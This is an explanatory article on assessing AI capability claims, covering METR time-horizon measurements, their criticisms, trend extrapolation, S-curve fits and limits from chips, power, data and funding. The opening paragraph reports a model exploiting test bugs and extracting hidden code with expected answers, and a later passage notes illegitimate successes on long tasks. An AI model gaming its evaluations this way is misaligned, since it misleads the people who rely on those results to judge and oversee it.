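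Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

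Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take a month off to do it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR estimated how long the new long tasks would take people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

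### Criticisms of the level and of the trend

Some criticisms of METR's chart concern its level and others its trend. If every model's true horizon were a third of the published figure, AI would be less capable than the chart suggests, but horizons would still double just as often. The trend is wrong only if that ratio changes from one generation of models to the next.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Both objections are valid for the length of the horizon, but the success rate and the field have much less effect on the trend, at least where METR has data. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by about nine tenths. At 99%, the formula above gives about 20 seconds, though METR publishes no such figure because it would need many more short tasks to measure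 one. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. But it finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and it found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points.

Marcus also thinks that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. This matters for predicting what another round of scaling will bring, though it doesn't reduce what the whole system can do today. A year earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, he and Ernest Davis had argued that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. METR agrees that it is very imperfect.

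Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human timings. For HCAST, the source of most of the longer tasks, METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three each. METR also paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it offered bonuses for speed. If the testers were equally slow on every task, all the horizons are too long by the same factor and the trend is unchanged. METR says its times are probably too long.

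Random error in the timings distorts the trend more. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, and only the newest models succeed at many of those. A rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but would barely change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The latest part of the chart is therefore probably too steep, though even a 40% cut would undo less than one doubling.

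Several other problems also affect the newest models most:

- **Curve fitting.** Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow and pushes up the 50% horizon of the strongest models. When METR's analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Correcting a separate mistake in the fitting, in March 2026, lowered them by up to 20%.
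- **Public tasks.** METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so models could have seen them in training. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.
- **Choice of tasks.** When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. That alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

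The hardest criticism to settle is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Most work involves other people, changing circumstances and mistakes that have consequences, and the tasks have little of this. Witkin points out that in the original 2025 results no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. This clearly affects estimates of what models can do now. It also affects the estimated rate of improvement if models are improving more slowly at messy work than at tidy work.

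Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's results overstate the length of jobs AI can do and how fast that length is growing. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on jobs of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for impossible tasks and faulty tools. In METR's tests, Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

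Part of that gap comes from different ways of measuring time. As Naam notes, an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a short job at OpenAI might count as a long one on METR's scale. The difference in growth is harder to explain, but one possible reason is that OpenAI's staff choose which jobs to give the agents. If they hand over harder ones as the models improve, progress will look slower than it is. OpenAI warns that the mix of jobs may have changed, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Even so, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents are improving fast at real work inside the company, though from a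 lower level, and four to eight months of data aren't enough to tell whether they are improving as fast as METR's chart shows.

Performance also varies a lot within one company's research. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Designing evaluations takes judgement, and when METR's staff scored some that AI had designed, they found none useful. But they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

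### How quickly "AI cannot" goes out of date

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored below 1%. It was correct to write that month that AI couldn't do such puzzles, but the claim was out of date by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The 100% is evidence of Astra's capability, but the standard setup allows a fairer comparison between companies' models and shows how much of Astra's result depended on the adaptation. By either score, a statement that was true in March was badly wrong eight months later.

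People who follow the field closely can also underestimate AI. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's result, she had called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

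A claim that AI can do something stays true longer than a claim that it cannot, because a properly demonstrated capability rarely disappears. But the original evidence for the capability may have been bad. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore pass by remembering a solution, or fail despite giving a correct one. A new score on a benchmark with these flaws is weak evidence of what AI can or cannot do.

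### How to check a claim about what AI can do

1. Write down the task and the success rate.
2. Find out which model produced the evidence and when somebody tested it. A paper published this month may report on a model from last year.
3. Decide which kind of system the claim is about: free product, best public model, model with tools, or unreleased model. If a product passes some requests to a weaker model, check which one answered.
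4. Search for newer results by the name of the benchmark and the names of the latest models. For "AI cannot", also try the best public model yourself, with suitable tools and new examples.
5. Check the test for saturation, leaked answers, marking errors and cheating, and look at the interval as well as the headline number.
6. Restate the claim with its date, system and success rate, and check it again when a new frontier model appears.

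One clean success refutes the claim that AI can never do a task, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it can't. If a model fails ten independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might also succeed more often with a better setup, which those attempts didn't test.

Suppose someone says in May 2026 that AI can do two days of a programmer's work, citing Mythos Preview's 16 hours. It would be more accurate to say that an early version of a model the public couldn't use, working with tools, had about an even chance of completing self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer at least 16 hours. The lower limit of that estimate was 8.5 hours, and at 80% reliability the figure was about four hours. Someone else's reply that AI can't do a day's programming could be true of a free chatbot,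 or of a job where the work must be right 99 times in 100, but the speaker would have to specify that.

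## Projecting a trend from past measurements

A single measurement doesn't show how fast AI is improving. That takes a series of measurements, and extrapolation extends a trend fitted to such a series into the future. It has six steps:

1. Choose a measure that is relevant to the claim and still has room to rise.
2. Choose a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal improvements.
3. Fit a line or curve to the past results.
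4. Test the fit by hiding the newest results and checking how well the older ones predict them.
5. Project the trend forward, but not much further than the test supports.
6. State the error, including the chance that the curve has the wrong shape.

### Choosing a measure and a scale

Two reasonable measures can give very different rates of improvement, even when they use the same test results, so a doubling time should be quoted with the measure it refers to. METR's usual measure is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

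Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Percentages are a poor scale for a trend, because a gain of two points can be a large improvement or a small one. Log-odds are usually better:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate written as a fraction, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
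| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is almost as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. The scale suits AI tests because of the S-shaped curve METR fits to each model's results. On that curve, the log-odds of success at a task of length t are β × ln(h/t), where h is the model's 50% horizon. Doubling h therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds at every task length (about 0.42 when β is 0.6), but the gain in percentage points depends on the model's starting success rate.

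Suppose a model family starts at 2% on a benchmark and gains exactly 1 in log-odds every year. Its scores will be 2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89% and 96%. Although the rate of improvement in log-odds is constant, someone who looks at the first three scores will think little is happening, someone who looks at the middle ones will see a sudden leap, and someone who looks at the last three will see a plateau.

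The choice of scale can also change which of two gains looks larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents improved by 23 percentage points on shorter research tasks (23% to 46%) and 22 on longer ones (13% to 35%). In log-odds, the gains are 1.05 and 1.28, so on that scale the agents improved more on the longer tasks.

Log-odds need adjusting when a model can score points by guessing, or when faulty questions make 100% impossible. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores about 25%, so a raw score of 40% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

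Even after adjustment, the scale depends on an assumption about how difficulty works. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If so, no benchmark alone can show whether progress is speeding up. Time horizons were meant to help because they are measured in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the test.

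*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a trend that begins with GPT-4 in 2023 includes this easy stretch.

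Despite this finding, the two statisticians got almost the same points as METR's chart when they estimated each model's general ability directly and rescaled the result. They don't dispute that the growth has been exponential, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the current set's maximum of about 30 hours should keep getting harder at the same rate.

### Fitting a doubling time and projecting it

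METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, and the projection is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of days since then, and d is the doubling time in days.

METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it will double 365/129 = 2.83 times in a year. That multiplies it by 2^2.83, or about 7.1, and brings it to about 85 hours, or two working weeks. If it doubles every 196 days, it will double 1.86 times in a year and reach about 44 hours.

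Both doubling times come from METR's data. When METR introduced its enlarged task set, it estimated doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), and 88.6 days for those since 2024. Metavert reports a later fit of 129 days for models since 2023 (104 to 158). The estimate for the whole period has also fallen slightly, to about 188 days, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. That would raise the slower one-year projection from 44 hours to 46.

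| Doubling time | Models in the fit | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 44 hours | 159 hours | 577 hours |
| 129 days | Since 2023 | 85 hours | 606 hours | 4,310 hours |
| 88.6 days | Since 2024 | 209 hours | 3,630 hours | 63,000 hours |

The first two projections differ by a factor of 2 after one year, 4 after two and 7.5 after three. After three years, the first reaches about three and a half months of full-time work and the second a little over two years. The bottom row reaches about 31 years of work by early 2029, which is a good reason to distrust a three-year projection from a trend that had run for only about two years.

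A projection can also be wrong because its starting level is wrong. If the true horizon was half the published one, every projected date should be one doubling time later, here 129 days, however far ahead the date is. If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the projected date grows with every year of the projection. Naam calculates that horizons derived from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the jobs that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI were improving as fast at real work as on METR's tests, it would reach the same level about 21 months later. The more serious part of Naam's case is therefore the evidence that AI is improving more slowly at real work.

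In a one-year projection, the largest source of error is uncertainty about the starting value. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which becomes 36 to 469 hours after a year at the 129-day doubling time. Starting from the 12-hour figure and varying only the doubling time across its interval gives 60 to 137 hours. By the third year, the two sources of error are about equally large, and each alone gives a range of more than tenfold. Starting from the newest record also biases the projection upward, because a model can set a record partly by luck. As Lee points out, Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line, so some of its lead may be noise, which a one-year projection multiplies by seven.

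The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and reran the analysis in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every rerun. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

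### Testing the fit on later results

A curve with enough adjustable parameters can match any past data, so a close match to that data is weak evidence that the curve will predict future results. A fairer test is to fit the curve only to the earlier results and compare its predictions with the later ones.

A small version of this test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which in January 2026 had the longest horizon METR had measured, 5.3 hours on the enlarged task set. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 196 days would give a horizon of nearly 9 hours by then, and a doubling time of 131 days would give 11. METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The faster trend was closer to the measurement, but both predictions are inside the interval, the slower one barely. Cotra calculated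 in January 2026 that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the best measured horizon was close to that by spring.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran the test far more thoroughly in April. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
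- an index built from several sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to research-level questions
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Two others allowed a break in the line, either between reasoning models and the rest or wherever the data suggested one. The other five bend upwards: a line with a small logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. METR's measure was a logarithm, so on that measure a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

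Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted them to only the earliest results, at least four or five points for each curve, and predicted all the later ones. It then added one more result, refitted the curves, and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. Epoch measured the average size of the errors at several distances into the future and chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies, and checked whether removing a single result would change which curve predicted best.

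Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study shows that progress sped up but doesn't establish how fast it will be in the future.

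WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. One possible reason is that the test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not trained models for. Another is that Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward models for correct ones during training. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that progress remained exponential on tasks a computer can check, but that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Projections from these measures therefore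 support claims about software far better than claims about management, diplomacy or choosing what to research.

The two-line curve succeeded, but Epoch chose to separate reasoning models only after they had appeared. Nobody fitting a line to past scores in early 2024 could have put the break in the right place, and the next break may be just as hard to foresee.

### Whether the curve has already turned

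Exponential growth can't continue for ever, and often it turns out to be the first part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, which statisticians call a logistic or sigmoid curve, is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the date of the turning point. At the turning point H has reached half its ceiling and is gaining more hours per month than it ever will again.

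Early data can't show where the ceiling is, because an S-curve bends so little at first. Its doubling time is d / (1 − H/K), where d is the initial doubling time, H is the current level and K is the ceiling. If d is 129 days, the doubling time is still only 143 days when H is a tenth of the ceiling, well within METR's interval of 104 to 158. It is 172 days at a quarter of the ceiling and 258 at half. With measurements as noisy as METR's, a forecaster might see no clear slowdown until most of the doublings were over. Similarly, METR says it didn't fit an S-curve because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings.

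In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

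Their S-curve fits the data closely, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, the comparison isn't fair. They scored both curves by their errors in minutes, which is what they fitted their own curve to minimise. METR's method minimises errors in the logarithm of the time instead. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. They didn't test either curve on later results.

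On an S-curve, the ceiling is twice the height at the turning point. The record-setting models just before and after 6 June 2025 were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling would be roughly three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 scored 4.8 hours on the same task set. METR published that result in December 2025, before the paper came out, but the paper didn't include it. The intervals for Opus 4.5 were wide enough to leave some doubt about whether it had passed the ceiling. Later results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview removed that doubt, since even the lower ends of their intervals, 5 and 8.5 hours, are above the ceiling.

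Ge and colleagues also offered a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the extra ability it gains from reasoning. They put the first curve's turning point in November 2024 and projected the second's for June 2026. The combined curve stays close to a seven-month doubling until about July 2026 and then levels off. Its projections were too low even before then. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about four and a half hours by April 2026, roughly half the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval. METR's change of task set might explain part of the gap, but it raised no retested model's result by more than 55%. METR's November finding of continued exponential progress on checkable tasks is also evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for that kind of work.

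The combined model is still useful because Ge and colleagues prove that a series of S-curves multiplied together can look exponential until the last one flattens. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart depends on a supply of new techniques, and the line wouldn't show in advance that the supply was running out. They describe the paper as a plausible alternative and say continued exponential growth is plausible too. The later conference version has a more confident title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

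The same problem affects people who expect acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of results up to GPT-5.2, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time and found that all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the average forecast was September 2028 for a one-month horizon and July 2032 for a 125-year horizon. With a steadily increasing growth rate, those dates moved up to November 2027 and December 2029. With an S-curve, the forecasts almost never reached either horizon. Past scores alone can't show which shape is right, so a forecaster has to look at what is driving the growth.

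### Signs of a bad extrapolation

An unexplained start date is one of the easiest faults to spot in a projection. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, about 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. Someone could choose a start date to make a chart frightening or reassuring, so an honest projection shows the results for several. The arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to give recent years more weight, but it may not justify extending the recent pace indefinitely. *METR time horizons now 10x year* agrees that growth has sped up since 2024 but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training that produced the gains takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

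Choosing which models to include can distort a trend in the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects METR's 80% horizon to the end of 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models in the data that have "gpt" in their names. That rule leaves out OpenAI's o3, which held the record in spring 2025, and includes gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The projection also extends five years past the end of the data, which cover less than seven years.

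A saturated measure can make progress look slower or faster than it is. Progress can seem to plateau when a percentage score nears its maximum, while a few successes through luck or cheating on METR's hardest tasks can produce a very long time horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparently successful attempts illegitimate, according to Metavert. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration on METR's chart was real or a statistical artefact. Epoch's other measures make a real acceleration since 2024 more likely, but they don't confirm the size of the latest jumps.

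A projection is also suspect when it covers a longer period than the data it is based on, or extends far beyond the range anyone has measured. The trend since 2023 rests on about three years of results, so a three-year projection is already at the limit. The 4,310-hour figure is also more than 140 times the length of the longest task METR used to fit the trend. Nobody has shown that a two-year project relates to a 30-hour task the way a 30-hour task relates to a 15-minute one.

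The last common fault is to ignore a break in the trend, or to invent one. A single line from 2019 to 2026 misses the change that came with reasoning models and would have predicted too little for 2026. An invented break usually comes from choosing where to draw a line through a handful of points. According to Naam, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's internal index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw the chart without trend lines, with public models only, and with one family of models at a time. The points also fitted a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a jump brings every later date forward by a fixed amount, while faster growth brings distant dates forward by more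 than near ones. Telling them apart requires several more models after the supposed break.

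## Checking whether compute, data and money can keep growing

A trend in AI scores lasts only as long as its causes do. The main causes so far have been growing supplies of chips, power, data, money and research. Anyone projecting the trend forward therefore needs to check whether these supplies can keep growing, and what would happen to progress if they can't.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a shortage of compute would do to METR's trend. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that

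growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth in its compute from about 2028. On those plans, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it would come seven years late.

As a test, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

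The model fits events since then less well. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, while training compute has grown at roughly its old pace, so c hasn't been constant. The faster trend also changes when horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours). If they double every 129 days from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they would get there in mid-2027, before OpenAI's expected slowdown begins. Compute matters more to projections that run into the 2030s.

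### When chips, power and data might run short

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, and the computing performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed growth, with bigger budgets contributing roughly three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by about 50% a year.

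The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the size of training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it lasted, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. If training compute grows fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, that share will pass 10% in 2027 and 40% in 2029. Epoch assumes that a single company could obtain 10% to 40% of the supply. Longer training runs would push these dates back.

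Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its August 2024 report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, considered a training run 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Chips should become about four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and training for three times as long would spread the energy use over more time. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together drew about 20 gigawatts on average at the time of the report.

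Today's largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace a single site would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. A company could also spread a training run over several sites, or pay for new power stations three to five years in advance.

The limit on data is the least certain. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, and training datasets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year. Images, audio and video might triple the supply. Human-written text could run short, but developers increasingly use compute to make training data. They have a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a data shortage might slow progress in fields such as management but have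 little effect on mathematics and programming.

The table converts Epoch's 2024 estimates into dates. It starts from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The last column shows when training runs would reach the low and high ends of each range if they grew fivefold a year from that point.

| Limit | Recent growth | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Year the trend reaches it |
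|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Largest site: 2.3-fold a year | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chips | New capacity: 2.5-fold a year | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | Datasets: 2.7-fold a year | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Delays between training steps | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2030 to 2033 |

Delays limit training because some steps must happen one after another, and extra chips don't shorten them. Overall, Epoch estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030. The fivefold trend would reach that size in spring 2029, so anyone who projects it past that date needs to explain where the extra power and chips will come from.

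### Whether the money will last

Spending has no physical limit, but it can stop quickly. The five largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grows by about 23%, according to Epoch figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

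Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that spending had begun to exceed operating cash flow by the second quarter of 2026. If both growth rates continued from that point, the companies would have to fund about 28% of their spending from other sources after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three. They are still very profitable and have other ways to raise money. Alphabet, for example, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

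Borrowing makes the build-out more fragile. The Decoder reports that Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, which they have to repay even if AI earns less than investors expect. Some of the market unease is about circular deals, according to Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025* (2025), an essay from a venture capital firm. In a circular deal, a chipmaker might, for example, invest in a customer that spends the money on its chips. One company's trouble can then spread to its suppliers and lenders.

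There is also evidence that funding will remain available for now. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Its *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which makes the debts easier to repay. But Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry, so its access to money is weak evidence that less successful borrowers will have the same access.

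Even willing investors may spend more slowly as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that investors would want to see returns from one round of building before paying for the next, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for those returns. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two or three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch calculated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. Its later figures show no slowdown yet, with compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

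A financial crisis could come in any year, and nobody can predict when from a growth rate. Its effect on AI would be partly delayed, because installed chips would keep running and some half-built data centers would still open. Models could therefore keep improving for a year or two after funding stopped.

### Whether research can keep up

Research effort is harder to count than chips, so analysts usually measure its results. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 17 each year.

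If algorithms kept improving at this rate after compute stopped growing, overall progress would slow by a little over half. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so it would eventually stall as well. Their appendix adds human labour to the model. If labour and compute matter equally and the number of researchers stops growing, algorithms improve at half their former rate.

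We can't derive a date from this, because nobody knows how quickly good ideas are running out or how far AI can replace human researchers. Research is therefore the input most likely to make a forecast wrong, in either direction.

### What ten times the compute buys

Even if compute keeps growing, it might buy less and less. Researchers describe the return with scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs. A common form is

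L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict every next word in a text. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data, and α sets how fast the reducible error falls.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving it takes about a million times the compute, or almost nine years if compute grows fivefold a year. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so they don't show that it has broken down.

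Performance on tasks can improve far more than 11%. At OpenAI, time horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so ten times the compute came with roughly ten times the horizon. Better algorithms explain part of this, but a small fall in error can also make a large difference. A model's loss on a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose that ten words in a 1,000-word solution decide whether the answer is right, and that the solution's reducible loss totals 100, with 12 of it on those ten words.

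An 11% improvement lowers the total loss by 11. If all of it comes from the deciding words, their loss drops from 12 to 1, and the chance of getting all ten right rises from e^(−12), about 1 in 160,000, to e^(−1), or 37%. If the improvement spreads evenly over the text, the chance rises only to about 1 in 44,000. If the model only gets better at guessing punctuation, the chance doesn't rise. The scaling law predicts the size of the improvement but not which words it will affect.

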